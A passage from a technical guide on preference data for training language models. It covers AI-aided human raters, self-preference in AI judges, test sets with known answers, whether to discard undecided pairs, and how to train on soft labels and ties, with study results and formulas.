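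Dividing the sentences by whether the AI's verdict was correct shows why. Raters who saw its reasoning and verdict were right on 86% of the sentences the AI had judged correctly, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. But when the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided raters. Evidence alone raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right. Where it was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with evidence and 61.5% without help. (The two unaided figures average about 67%, not 69.3%, so the overall gain from evidence may be four points or six.) Showing raters two opposing arguments neither helped nor hurt, possibly because they ignored both.

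With evidence and majority votes, the combined method reached 91.3% on the full set. But raters from earlier rounds could take part again, so some of the gain over 89.3% may come from practice. In the third round, the combined method reached 90.3% with no help for the raters. By then, evidence no longer improved accuracy on the hard sentences, and the version of the help that included verdicts and confidence scores lowered the odds of a correct rating by about 27%.

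Recchia and colleagues studied raters who knew less than the AI. They asked 192 people four two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the model, an older version of GPT-3.5, was usually but not always right. When asked directly, the model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly.

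| Help | Task | Raters without help | Raters with help | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search results and quoted evidence | 280 hard sentences (Jain and colleagues) | 69.3% | 73.3% | 60.5% |
| Conversation with the model | Law, medicine and Lojban (Recchia and colleagues) | 55% | 69% | 75% |
| The same, after reading arguments for both answers | Law, medicine and Lojban (Recchia and colleagues) | 55% | 73% | 75% |

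The conversations helped a great deal, but participants would have done even better by accepting the model's direct answer every time. When that answer was wrong, they ended up with the correct one in only 72 of 192 cases. In 20 of these, the model had switched to the correct answer during the conversation. On average, even when the model's answer was wrong, talking to the model roughly doubled the odds people gave that answer.

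Reading arguments for both sides made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but it did not significantly increase the overall gain from the conversation. Their stated probabilities also fit the results less well. In a second experiment, participants researched GPT-4's long answers online to check them. They became more confident in the answers, including the incorrect ones, whether or not the model had guided their research.

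Written critiques also have a mixed record. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work on CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that points out flaws in other models' output. CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people who used it did no better than CriticGPT alone. *EduPanel* describes a milder problem. Experts often recognized that the AI was wrong and left their ratings unchanged, but 17% of the ratings they revised after seeing a planted error counted as misdirected.

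These results favor showing raters evidence they can check and withholding the AI's verdict, at least until they have recorded their own. They also suggest retesting the aid as raters gain experience.

### When an AI judge prefers its own work

Since the AI was often more accurate than the raters, a team might want to replace them with an AI judge. The judge also needs to be tested on answers whose quality is known, because it may favor its own. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) note in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* that earlier work found signs of this preference in language models, often stronger in larger and more capable ones.

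A model that prefers its own answer when judging may be right, because a strong model's answer may be better. Chen, Wei and colleagues point out that the earlier studies relied mainly on subjective tasks, where bias is hard to separate from a real difference in quality. On problems with checkable answers, a team can compare how often a judge wrongly prefers its own answer with how often it wrongly prefers another model's. Only the amount by which the first rate exceeds the second is evidence of bias toward itself.

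### Building the test set

Three hundred pairs are enough for most purposes. The prompts should come from the same source as the ordinary prompts, and raters should have their usual time and tools.

| Pairs | How the team knows the better answer | What the pairs test |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | It planted one error in a copy of a correct answer | Whether raters notice a small flaw |
| 100 | A program or a worked solution confirms that one real model answer is right and the other wrong | Whether raters see through a convincing mistake |
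| 100 | Two experts chose the same answer independently, with no time limit | Whether raters recognize quality that no program can check |

As with golden questions, raters should not know which pairs are tests. In half of the pairs in the second and third groups, the worse answer should be the longer or more polished one. Requiring two experts to agree removes the pairs closest in quality, so accuracy on the third group will probably be higher than on similar pairs in ordinary work.

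If 20 raters each judge 150 pairs, they cast 3,000 votes, which gives ten votes for each of 300 pairs. At the pace of Jain and colleagues' first group, this would take about 120 hours of rating in total.

Ten votes on one pair give less information than ten votes on different pairs, because some pairs are hard for everyone. If ρ is the correlation between two raters' success on the same pair, n votes on that pair are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes. With ρ at 0.2, ten votes are equivalent to about 3.6. If raters are right 75% of the time, the 95% interval for their accuracy is then about ±4.5 percentage points for each group of 100 pairs, which puts d′ between 0.76 and 1.17. The interval is about ±2.6 points for all 300 pairs and about ±7 for a single rater. If ρ is higher, adding pairs will help much more than adding votes per pair.

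After the raters vote, an expert should recheck the answer key for every pair that nine or ten raters got wrong, and for a random sample of the other pairs. Without the random sample, the team will find only those mistakes in the key whose correction raises the raters' scores.

The same set can test an AI aid if the team randomly assigns raters to work with or without it. If the aid is right on 90% of the pairs, it could mislead raters on only 30, so the team should add pairs until the aid is wrong on about 100. The team should report raters' accuracy separately for pairs the aid got right and pairs it got wrong. Before comparing aided raters with the aid alone, the team should weight the two results by how often the aid is right and wrong in ordinary work.

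## Deciding whether to discard the pairs raters cannot separate

Leaving undecided pairs out of training is the easiest option, but research on this choice looks contradictory. Several studies report large gains from dropping "difficult" pairs, while one reports good results from keeping only the most difficult tenth. Part of the conflict arises because these studies use "difficult" for three different properties of a pair.

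### Split votes, small margins and high loss

Wang and colleagues filtered HelpSteer2-Preference by how people voted on each pair. They dropped 10% of the pairs because the votes were widely spread and 22% because the average vote was near zero, but they do not report what training on these pairs would have done. *RA-DPO* (2026), a paper on training language models to detect sexism, also uses agreement among human annotators, which it combines with the model's own confidence to rank pairs.

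An AI scorer may give the two answers similar scores, leaving a small margin between them. Lin, Lu and colleagues (*Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, 2025) took the margin from a reward model trained on the same data. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right*, 2026) took it from language models' ratings of each answer. Qi, Xu and Jin (*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, 2025) used DPO's implicit reward, which takes the place of a score. They computed it with a Llama 3 model that had already been through preference-based training, not with the model they were about to train.

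Finally, the model in training may have a high loss on the pair, which means it predicts the recorded winner badly. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) split their data in half, trained a model on each half with DPO and computed its loss on the other half. They did this three times and averaged the losses.

These properties often do not occur together. When HelpSteer2's raters gave two answers the same helpfulness score, their direct comparisons still favored one of them in 45.5% of cases. People who skim the two growth tables with the swapped digits will disagree about which is better, while a scorer that can do the arithmetic will give the pair a large margin. Even the model-based measures may disagree. Gao and colleagues found that low-loss and high-loss pairs had heavily overlapping margins, both from a reward model and from GPT-4's ratings, although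 Pang and colleagues report a clear correlation.

| Study | What makes a pair difficult | Who labeled the pairs | What the study kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Split votes | Three to five people per pair | About 70%, the clearest |
| Lin and colleagues | Small margin from a reward model | One person per pair | 40% to 60% at best, the largest margins |
| Pang and colleagues | Small margin between AI ratings | Language models | Everything, with a different loss for the smallest margins |
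| Qi and colleagues | Small or negative implicit reward gap | Automatic scoring in three datasets, people in two | The most difficult 10% |
| Gao and colleagues | High loss in the model being trained | Language models | 50% of the larger dataset, the lowest losses |

The last two rows conflict. The DPO loss rises as the winner's implicit reward falls relative to the loser's, so the pairs with the smallest gap between the two rewards have the highest loss under the scoring model. Qi and colleagues therefore kept the kind of pair that Gao and colleagues dropped, though the two groups used different scoring models. When the scoring model gives a higher implicit reward to the answer that lost the vote, the gap is negative and the pair counts as even more difficult.

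### The case for discarding

Discarding pairs that raters cannot separate has been common practice for some time. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of building those models, describes training only on pairs in which raters marked one answer as clearly better and dropping pairs with similar answers.

The theoretical argument is that a single vote moves the scores most on the pairs where it is least informative. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, a vote raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's in proportion to 1 − P, where P is the probability the model gave to that vote. This factor is 0.5 for either vote when the scores are equal, but only about 0.05 for a vote for the higher-scored output when the gap is 3.

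Lin and colleagues make a related argument by comparing the loss on one vote with the loss averaged over all the votes raters might cast. When the favorite wins, the squared difference between the two is (1 − p)²Δ², where Δ is the pair's gap and p is the probability of a vote for the favorite. They conclude that removing pairs with small gaps reduces this error because it raises p. But removing them also raises Δ², and the error is already zero at a gap of zero, where either vote gives a loss of 0.69. The case for discarding these pairs is therefore stronger when stated in terms of the push.

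Their experiment is more persuasive than their formula. They trained reward models on Anthropic's HH data, keeping between 40% and 100% of the pairs, and used each one to train a language model. GPT-4 then compared each language model's answers with the human-preferred answers in HH.

| Language model | All pairs | Best random subset | Best subset by margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Llama 3B | 65% | 62% | 70% |
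| Llama-2-7B | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 64% | 69% | 75% |

The random subsets show that the gain does not come just from training on less data. Lin and colleagues chose the best share for each model after seeing these results, so the figures in the last column are probably somewhat too high. They also had GPT-4 judge 512 of the training pairs 12 times each. GPT-4's choices matched the human labels less than half the time among the fifth of pairs with the smallest margins, compared with 83% among the fifth with the largest. This suggests that human labels on small-margin pairs often carry little information, at least when GPT-4's choices are the standard of comparison.

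Gao and colleagues found larger gains. They trained on the half of UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 pairs scored by GPT-4, that had the lowest loss. Compared with ordinary DPO, this raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 12.5% to 28.9% for Mistral-7B and from 15.5% to 25.3% for Llama-3-8B. They advertise these as gains of 9 to 16 percentage points, but after correction for answer length, the gains were 12.0 and 6.7 points.

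They argue that the dropped pairs are mostly too hard for the model rather than mislabeled. As evidence, they reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs in a smaller dataset, Argilla-7k, and performance still declined when training reached them. But reversing all the labels could help only if more than half were wrong. If 30% were wrong, the reversal would leave 70% wrong. And if neither answer was better, the reversal would replace one arbitrary label with another. The test therefore rules out that most of the labels were wrong, but not that many were wrong or that many pairs were ties.

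Reversing labels can work when it is selective. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes reversing only the labels that two strong reward models contradicted, and people agreed with 92% of the reversals. With one weaker reward model instead, they agreed with only 57%. A team can also drop pairs whose labels a reward model contradicts. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that doing so improved Llama and Qwen models on almost all benchmarks.

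Gao and colleagues have better evidence for their explanation from models of different sizes. On Argilla-7k, the best share of pairs to keep was 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters, 71% for one with 7 billion and 81% for one with 14 billion. A larger model can't learn a true tie either, so some of the pairs that hurt the smallest model probably contain a real difference that it could not learn, unless larger models tolerate bad labels better.

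Small margins cause a further problem specific to DPO. Its loss depends only on how the two answers' probabilities change relative to each other. If training halves the winner's probability and cuts the loser's to a quarter, the loss improves even though the model is now less likely to write either answer. Pang and colleagues cite earlier work that found that this happens especially often when the two answers are similar. When they trained Llama-3-8B on three sets of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs, the results worsened as the margins got smaller.

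### The case for keeping

Qi and colleagues argue that a model learns the most from pairs near the boundary, because it learns little from a choice it already gets right. They kept the 10% of each dataset with the smallest implicit reward gaps and report that training on this subset beat training on the full data in over 67.5% of cases.

Their tables support a weaker claim. Language models trained with DPO on the small subset scored higher than those trained on the full data in seven of eight comparisons, but the length-corrected differences on AlpacaEval 2 were +2.4, +1.1, +0.1 and −0.03 points. With about 800 prompts, differences of a point or two may be due to chance. Reward models trained on the subset scored higher in 11 of 20 comparisons on RewardBench, but those trained on the full data had the better total score on three of four datasets. Matching the full data with a tenth of the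 pairs is still useful when computing time is short. On one dataset, selection and training together took 83 minutes instead of 126.

Training on less data also explains part of the result. Training on the full Skywork dataset gave a score of 18.1% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 19.6% for a random tenth and 20.6% for the selected tenth, so most of the improvement did not require selecting particular pairs.

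Pang and colleagues give a different reason to keep small-margin pairs: their answers may be good even if the comparison is worthless. They first trained with DPO on the pairs with larger margins, starting with the largest. For the remaining 7,387 pairs, about 12% of UltraFeedback, they ignored the losing answer and trained the model to imitate the winner. With this method, Llama-3-8B had a length-corrected score of 14.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 9.4% for ordinary DPO. The score was lower when they stopped after the first stage, so the winning answers in the small-margin pairs were useful for training.

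But extending imitation to about 18,700 pairs lowered the score to 6.5%, and extending it to about 30,700 lowered it to 3.8%, almost the same as before any preference-based training. On Arena-Hard, the same Llama model won 16.6% of comparisons after the mixed training and 20.4% after ordinary DPO.

Imitation makes sense when both answers are good, because it then hardly matters which one the raters picked. It is a bad idea when both answers are wrong, or when raters missed an error and chose the table that ends at 1,692. Asking separately whether each answer is acceptable, as recommended earlier, would help a team avoid the first problem, but avoiding the second would need an expert check.

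### Why the results differ

Answer length accounts for some of the disagreement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to produce longer answers, which AI judges often prefer. When Pang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with that method and used GPT-4.1 as the judge, the raw win rate rose from 16.8% to 30.4%, but the length-corrected rate fell from 9.4% to 8.9%. The corrected rate also fell for Mistral-7B, from 5.1% to 3.9%. The large gains from discarding high-loss pairs may therefore depend on the judge and how it treats length.

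The share of data used also matters. Qi and colleagues found that their method did better than that of Gao and colleagues, but they gave every method only 10% of the data. Gao and colleagues had found that keeping too few pairs leaves only the simplest examples, and they got their best results by keeping between 50% and 81%. Qi and colleagues also describe Gao and colleagues' method as selecting pairs with large margins and low uncertainty, but the original method uses held-out loss.

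The same pair can help one model and hurt another. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, estimated how much a training step on each pair would reduce the loss on separate validation pairs. They divided 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs into thirds by this estimate and continued training two small models on each third. The lowest third made the models worse at telling winners from losers, and the highest third led to overfitting. The middle third worked best, but the pairs in it differed between models. A filter built for one model may therefore be wrong for another. In an extreme case, Pang and colleagues applied the high-loss filter to a version of Llama-3-8B that had already learned to follow instructions. The resulting model scored 3.3% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 19.5% for ordinary DPO. A drop that large suggests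 training failed for some other reason as well.

Two results on HH conflict, and the conflict remains unexplained. Qi and colleagues trained a reward model on the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps, and it reached 70.5% on RewardBench, close to the 71.1% for the full data. When Lin and colleagues kept the pairs with the smallest margins, accuracy fell below 50%. Lin and colleagues ignored the sign of the margin, while Qi and colleagues counted negative gaps as the smallest, which should have made the Qi subset the worse of the two. In the earlier study of HH labels, the eight reward models disagreed, on average, with at least 19% of the human choices. If the scorer used by Qi and colleagues was similar, their 10% subset would consist entirely of pairs where the scorer disagreed with the human label, and it is hard to see how training on those could produce a good reward model.

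### The evidence on human raters

Most of these results come from datasets labeled by models or other automatic scoring (UltraFeedback, Argilla-7k, Skywork and RLHFlow). The experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Pang and colleagues therefore did not test pairs that people cannot separate. A small difference between two GPT-4 scores means that GPT-4 rated the answers alike, but people might still find one plainly better. According to *When Data is the Algorithm*, people agree with UltraFeedback's labels only 59% to 68% of the time.

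HH has human labels, and so does SHP, a dataset of Reddit comments used by Qi and colleagues. But HH has only one vote per pair, and in both datasets a model classified which pairs were difficult.

There is little direct evidence on human disagreement. *RA-DPO* compared its selected pairs with random subsets of the same size and confirmed an earlier finding that subsets chosen by a score rarely do better than random ones. However, its task was classifying sexist content, which is quite different from choosing between two answers. On MultiPref, as described earlier, dropping the votes that raters had marked as unsure changed little. No study covered here has taken a large set of preference pairs with repeated human votes, removed the evenly split pairs and compared the result with a random subset of the same size.

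### What else discarding removes

Discarding the hardest pairs removes difficult topics first. The pairs near the cutoff that Gao and colleagues examined were correctly labeled, and they included a translation from Japanese to Filipino and a long addition that anyone with a calculator could check. After training on the easier half of UltraFeedback, Mistral-7B scored 14.5% on GSM8K, a test of grade-school math problems, compared with 30.4% after ordinary DPO. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%. Some of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, but the other three models also scored 1 to 6 points lower on GSM8K than with ordinary DPO.

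Keeping only difficult pairs did not preserve accuracy on reasoning either. Qi and colleagues' reward model scored 61% on RewardBench's reasoning questions when trained on the selected tenth of Skywork, compared with 84% when trained on the full data. Training on a random tenth gave 63%, so most of the drop came from having less data.

A filter on split votes also removes pairs on which people hold firm and opposite views. *Diverging Preferences* found many such pairs where one model had complied with a request and the other had refused. If all of them are removed, the reward model will have to score answers to borderline requests by extrapolating from cases on which everyone agreed. Agreement filters may also narrow the data in other ways. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) describes keeping only pairs on which several evaluators agreed, and reports slightly less diverse responses afterwards.

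Discarding these pairs also deprives the model of evidence that two answers can be equally good, or nearly so. Suppose three quarters of raters prefer answer A to answer B, which corresponds to a score gap of log 3, or 1.1. A team collects three votes on each pair and keeps only the unanimous ones. Among pairs like this one, the kept labels favor A 27 times as often as B, so training moves the gap toward log 27, or 3.3, as if about 96% of raters preferred A.

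Lin and colleagues saw a pattern consistent with this. As they removed more small-margin pairs, their reward models' predicted accuracy rose, while actual accuracy on the human labels stayed about the same. This mainly shows that the models became more confident, though Lin and colleagues count it as an improvement.

How much a team loses by dropping split pairs depends on the kind of disagreement in its data. In both example datasets with 63% raw agreement and three votes per pair, 55.5% of the pairs split two to one. In the all-or-nothing dataset, all of these pairs are coin tosses, so the team loses only the knowledge that they were ties. In the dataset of mild favorites, the majority label on the dropped pairs would have been right 75.5% of the time.

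### Training data and test sets

A team can sometimes justify removing undecided pairs from training, but removing them from a test set changes what the test measures. Suppose a reward model matches the majority on 85% of 600 clear pairs and on half of 400 undecided ones. Its accuracy is 71% on the whole set and 85% on the clear pairs, so a team that drops the undecided pairs can report higher accuracy without changing the model. The team should report both figures, along with the share of undecided pairs.

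Discarding ties can also exaggerate the difference between finished models. If model A wins 30 comparisons, model B wins 10 and 60 are tied, A wins 75% of the decided comparisons but only 60% if each tie counts as half a win. Users would notice the difference between the two models much less often than a reader given only the 75% figure would expect.

Undecided test pairs also need closer inspection, because they include errors that raters missed. If the team drops the pair with the swapped digits from its test set, it won't find out whether the model makes that mistake. Once an expert has established the right answer, the pair belongs with the clear pairs.

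The team should also choose how much to discard without looking at results on the final test. Gao and colleagues chose 50% for UltraFeedback after trying different shares on the AlpacaEval 2 prompts, then reported results on the same prompts. Their gains would have been more convincing if they had chosen the share using a separate set of prompts.

### A rule for deciding

A team should discard undecided pairs only if a new vote cannot predict the old ones, the answers contain no checkable error, and the filtered data beats a random subset of the same size. It can test these conditions in order:

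1. Have someone with the right tools check a sample of the undecided pairs for factual errors. If errors are common, check the rest, correct the labels and keep the pairs.
2. Collect one new vote on each of 400 undecided pairs that have a majority, and count how often it matches. For even splits, collect two new votes and compare them with each other. In the dataset of mild favorites the match rate would be 63%, and for coin tosses it would be 50%, with a margin of error of about five points. If the rate is clearly above 50%, keep the pairs.
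3. If the rate is close to 50%, ask the raters why. Where they stand by opposite choices, keep the individual votes, because a single winner would misrepresent them. Where they see no difference, the pair is a candidate for removal, or for training as a tie.
4. Count the candidates by topic, language and type of request. If the filter would remove half of the math pairs but only a fifth of the dataset, keep the math prompts and get new answers to them. *ROPO* (2024) describes a method that does this automatically for the prompts it filters out. In Llama 3's training on tool use, raters edited one of the answers when both had major problems.
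5. Train on all the pairs, on the filtered pairs and on a random subset of the same size. Compare the three models on prompts that played no part in choosing the filter, with a correction for length and separate results for reasoning. Discard the pairs only if the filtered version beats both of the others.

If the team filters by margin or loss instead of votes, it should skip to step 4 and repeat the comparison for each new model. Whichever filter it uses, it should store the discarded pairs with their votes, since a larger model may be able to learn from them.

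## Training on undecided pairs as ties or with less weight

A team that discards an undecided pair loses the information that the vote was close. If it keeps the pair, it can use that information in training by changing the label, the pair's weight or the formula that links scores to votes.

### What a vote share should teach

Suppose a share p of raters prefers answer A to answer B, and let d be the gap between their scores. In DPO, as described earlier, an answer's score is β times the log of its probability ratio.

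The average loss over all the raters' votes is:

−p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d)

The slope of this loss is σ(d) − p, so it is lowest where σ(d) = p, which means:

d = log( p / (1 − p) )

The ideal gap is 0 at an even split, 0.41 at 60% and 2.2 at 90%. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same result, although one of its equations has an extra factor of β that contradicts the rest of the derivation.

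β determines how far the language model has to move to reach this gap. The probability of A relative to B should grow by a factor of (p / (1 − p))^(1/β). With β at 0.1, that is about 58 for a 60% preference and 3.5 billion for a 90% preference. The second figure is less extreme than it looks, because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens (words or pieces of words). If both answers have 200 tokens, it is enough to raise the probability of each token in A by about 6% and lower that of each token in B by about 5%. At an even split the factor is 1, so the model should keep the two answers in the same proportion as before training.

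A hard label has no such stopping point. It records only the winner, so a three-to-two vote produces the same label as a unanimous one.

### Five alternatives on a three-to-two vote

**Soft labels** use the vote share as p. This is the same as training on all five votes separately and averaging the losses, so a team that has stored individual votes needs no special method. Soft labels work less well when there are few votes. A three-to-zero vote gives a share of 100%, which again has no finite ideal gap. Adding one imaginary vote for each answer lowers the share to 80% and makes the ideal gap 1.4.

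**Label smoothing** assumes that every label has the same probability ε of being wrong, and replaces p with 1 − ε. If ε is 0.1, the ideal gap is 2.2 for every pair, however close the vote was. Researchers call this method conservative DPO when they apply it to DPO.

**The noise-corrected loss** also assumes a constant ε, but tries to recover the loss that the correct labels would have given. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, define it as:

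[ (1 − ε) L(w, l) − ε L(l, w) ] / (1 − 2ε)

L(w, l) is the ordinary loss with the recorded winner, and L(l, w) is the same loss with the labels swapped. If A is truly better, the recorded winner is A with probability 1 − ε and B with probability ε. In the average over these two cases, the terms for the wrong label cancel, leaving the ordinary loss for a correct label.

**Loss weights** keep the majority label as the target but reduce the pair's influence by multiplying its loss by a number such as 2p − 1, where p is the majority's share of the votes. A three-to-two vote gets a weight of 0.2. The entropy weights from estimated reliability, described earlier, work this way. Hosseini and colleagues mention other recent examples, including RAPL (2025), which weights each judgment by its estimated reliability.

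*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) introduced **geometric averaging**, which multiplies d by the factor 2p − 1 inside the loss, giving −log σ((2p − 1)d).

The table shows how strongly each method pushes the gap toward A when A has won three votes to two. A negative number means training narrows the gap.

| Method | Push at a gap of 0 | At 0.41 | At 2.2 | Where the push ends |
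|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | Never |
| Soft label, p = 0.6 | 0.10 | 0 | −0.30 | 0.41 |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Noise-corrected loss on the majority label, ε = 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.23 | Never |
| Loss weight of 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 | Never |
| Geometric averaging | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 | Never |

At a gap of 0, the soft label and the weight of 0.2 have the same effect, but they differ once the gap is no longer 0. If other data has led the model to score A higher by 2.2, the soft label strongly narrows the gap, while the weighted loss still widens it slightly. At an even split, the weight 2p − 1 is zero, which has the same effect as discarding the pair, whereas a soft label of one half still trains the model to score the two answers equally.

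### Correcting for a known error rate

The noise-corrected loss has a simple interpretation when a pair has many votes. It is lowest where

σ(d) = (p − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

which is the same as multiplying the vote share's distance from one half by 1 / (1 − 2ε). With ε at 0.4, a 52% share becomes 60% and a 60% share becomes 100%. This is the right correction if raters vote for the worse answer 40% of the time on every pair, but it magnifies chance variation in the votes just as much. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that their bound on the error of the trained model grows by the same factor, so the amount of data needed grows by its square.

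| Error rate ε | Factor 1 / (1 − 2ε) | Data needed, compared with correct labels | Correct labels that 10,000 noisy ones replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.25 | 1.6 times | 6,400 |
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 2.8 times | 3,600 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 25 times | 400 |
| 0.45 | 10 | 100 times | 100 |
| 0.5 | Undefined | No amount is enough | 0 |

This suggests that the correction becomes impractical as raters approach chance. But in the experiment by Chowdhury and colleagues, it worked very well with 40% of the labels reversed. They had the language model GPT-2 Large continue movie reviews and used a sentiment classifier to decide which of two continuations was more positive. They kept only pairs with a clear difference, took 10,000 of them, reversed 40% of the labels at random and trained models on the result. The classifier then scored the trained models' reviews, with 1 as the most positive.

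| Training | Correct labels | 40% reversed, ordinary loss | 40% reversed, label smoothing | 40% reversed, noise-corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Reward model and reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The result does not apply to indistinguishable pairs. Every pair in the experiment had a right answer, the researchers knew the exact error rate, and the errors were independent of the text. The task was also easy, so the equivalent of 400 correct labels was apparently enough for the model to learn to write cheerful reviews.

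In the all-or-nothing dataset from earlier sections, raters all agree on 26% of the pairs and choose at random on the rest. If we count half of the random choices as errors, the average error rate is 37% and the correction factor is 3.8. The method would make each random push on the undecided pairs 3.8 times as strong at a gap of 0. It would also apply the correction to the clear pairs, which contain no errors, and there the loss falls without limit as the gap widens.

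A low ε seems to work best on real preference data. On Anthropic's HH dataset, Chowdhury and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.4 and got the best results with 0.1. For Llama-2-7B, the corrected loss then raised the win rate by 51% over the starting model, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO and 39% for label smoothing. If raters made independent errors on 10% of all pairs, two of them would agree 82% of the time. The Anthropic researchers who built the dataset agreed with crowd workers only about 63% of the time, which would imply an error rate near 25% under the same assumption. The best ε was lower than that, probably because errors are concentrated on close pairs and a value high enough for those pairs is harmful on the clear ones.

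*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, recommends values between 0.05 and 0.2 as covering most real annotation noise. If raters erred independently at those rates, they would agree 68% to 91% of the time. Several published figures for preference data are lower.

None of the five methods protects against errors that raters share. If nine out of ten raters choose the clear but wrong calculation, the noise-corrected loss with ε = 0.1 even treats the one correct vote as noise and raises the target to infinity.

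### Soft labels against weights

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* compares soft labels with ordinary DPO and geometric averaging. The vote shares came from an AI rater, Google's PaLM 2-L. For each pair, the researchers took the probabilities the rater gave to "(1)" and "(2)" as the better answer and averaged them over both orders of the answers. They used these shares to train a smaller model, PaLM 2-XS. The same AI rater then compared the trained model's answers with answers from PaLM 2-L. The table gives the percentage of comparisons the trained model won.

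| Dataset | Ordinary DPO | Soft labels | Geometric averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 16.9 | 17.2 | 19.3 |
| Anthropic, helpfulness | 86.2 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| Anthropic, harmlessness | 75.4 | 75.0 | 77.7 |
| Plans for everyday activities | 83.2 | 76.0 | 85.5 |
| The same, without shares of 80% or more | 84.8 | 68.6 | 86.9 |
| The same, with more low shares | 82.8 | 73.2 | 84.3 |

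Training on soft labels did worse than ignoring the vote shares on five of the six datasets, and the gap was largest where close votes were most common. Yet the models trained on soft labels were the best on average at predicting which answer the AI rater would prefer. Models trained with ordinary DPO predicted this correctly for 94% of pairs like those in training, but for only 62% to 66% of pairs with answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5.

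The paper attributes this to a mismatch between predicting preferences and writing good answers. Suppose the starting model usually writes mediocre answers and raters prefer a better kind 70% of the time. With soft labels, training stops once the model's implied preference reaches 70%, and the mediocre kind may still be the most likely output. Ordinary DPO and geometric averaging keep increasing the implied preference beyond that point. In the paper's simulation with 100 possible actions, soft labels left the most likely action in a region of low reward, while the other two methods moved it to a region of high reward.

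This explanation also suggests a simple remedy, lowering β, which the comparison doesn't rule out. The change in the model's probabilities is the ideal gap divided by β, so a lower β would let a model trained on soft labels move further. The researchers report that the best β for their planning data was 0.1 for ordinary DPO and 0.3 for geometric averaging, so the setting matters.

Soft labels may suit reward models better than DPO, because a reward model is trained only to predict preferences. The sentiment experiment supports this, since label smoothing helped with a separate reward model and hurt in DPO. But both findings come from artificial votes. A PaLM 2-L probability of 70% does not mean that 70% of people would choose the answer, and using the same AI model as rater and judge favors answers that model scores highly.

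### Two models of a tie

If raters had a tie button, a team can train on their ties directly, which requires a formula with three outcomes. The two standard formulas extend the Bradley-Terry rule, and both use a constant ν that sets how readily raters call ties. λ_A and λ_B stand for e raised to the power of each answer's score.

P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper proposed the following in 1967:

P(A wins) = λ_A / (λ_A + ν λ_B)

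P(tie) = (ν² − 1) λ_A λ_B / [ (λ_A + ν λ_B)(λ_B + ν λ_A) ]

The idea is that raters declare a tie when the difference they sense is below a threshold. For a gap d, P(A wins) is σ(d − log ν), where log ν is the threshold that the sensed difference in A's favor must exceed for A to win.

Roger Davidson's model of 1970 instead keeps the ratio of A's wins to B's wins at λ_A / λ_B, as in the Bradley-Terry rule, and makes ties proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities:

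P(A wins) = λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B + 2ν √(λ_A λ_B))

P(tie) = 2ν √(λ_A λ_B) / (λ_A + λ_B + 2ν √(λ_A λ_B))

For equally good answers, we can set λ_A = λ_B = 1. In the Rao-Kupper model with ν = 3, each answer then wins with probability 1/4, and a tie has probability 8/16 = 1/2. The Davidson model with ν = 1 also gives each answer 1/4 and a tie 2/4 = 1/2. With these values of ν, the two models give different probabilities as the gap in quality between the answers grows.

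| Gap in favor of A | Rao-Kupper, ν = 3: A wins / tie / B wins | Davidson, ν = 1: A wins / tie / B wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% / 50% / 25% | 25% / 50% / 25% |
| 1 | 48% / 42% / 11% | 39% / 47% / 14% |
| 2 | 71% / 25% / 4% | 53% / 39% / 7% |
| 4 | 95% / 5% / 1% | 78% / 21% / 1% |

A team can set ν from its own data by including some pairs whose two outputs are equally good by design, such as "About 1,629 people" and "Roughly 1,629 people." If raters call a fraction t of these pairs ties, ν is (1 + t) / (1 − t) in the Rao-Kupper model and t / (1 − t) in the Davidson model. When t is 80%, ν is 9 in the first model and 4 in the second, far above the usual settings of 3 and 1.

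Training DPO with the Davidson model at ν = 1 is mathematically the same as using soft labels that count each tie as half a vote for each answer, with β halved and the loss doubled. At ν = 1, the model gives a win for A probability σ(d/2)² and a tie probability 2σ(d/2)σ(−d/2). These are the probabilities that two independent forced choices, each with half the gap d, give two votes for A or one vote for each answer. A team that already has code for soft labels can use it.

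The Rao-Kupper model has no such shortcut. When the two scores are equal and ν = 3, it pushes up the winner's score in a clear pair with a strength of 0.75, compared with 0.5 for the Davidson model and ordinary DPO. For a tied pair whose scores differ by 2, it pulls the scores together almost three times as strongly as the Davidson model does.

### Adding tied pairs to DPO

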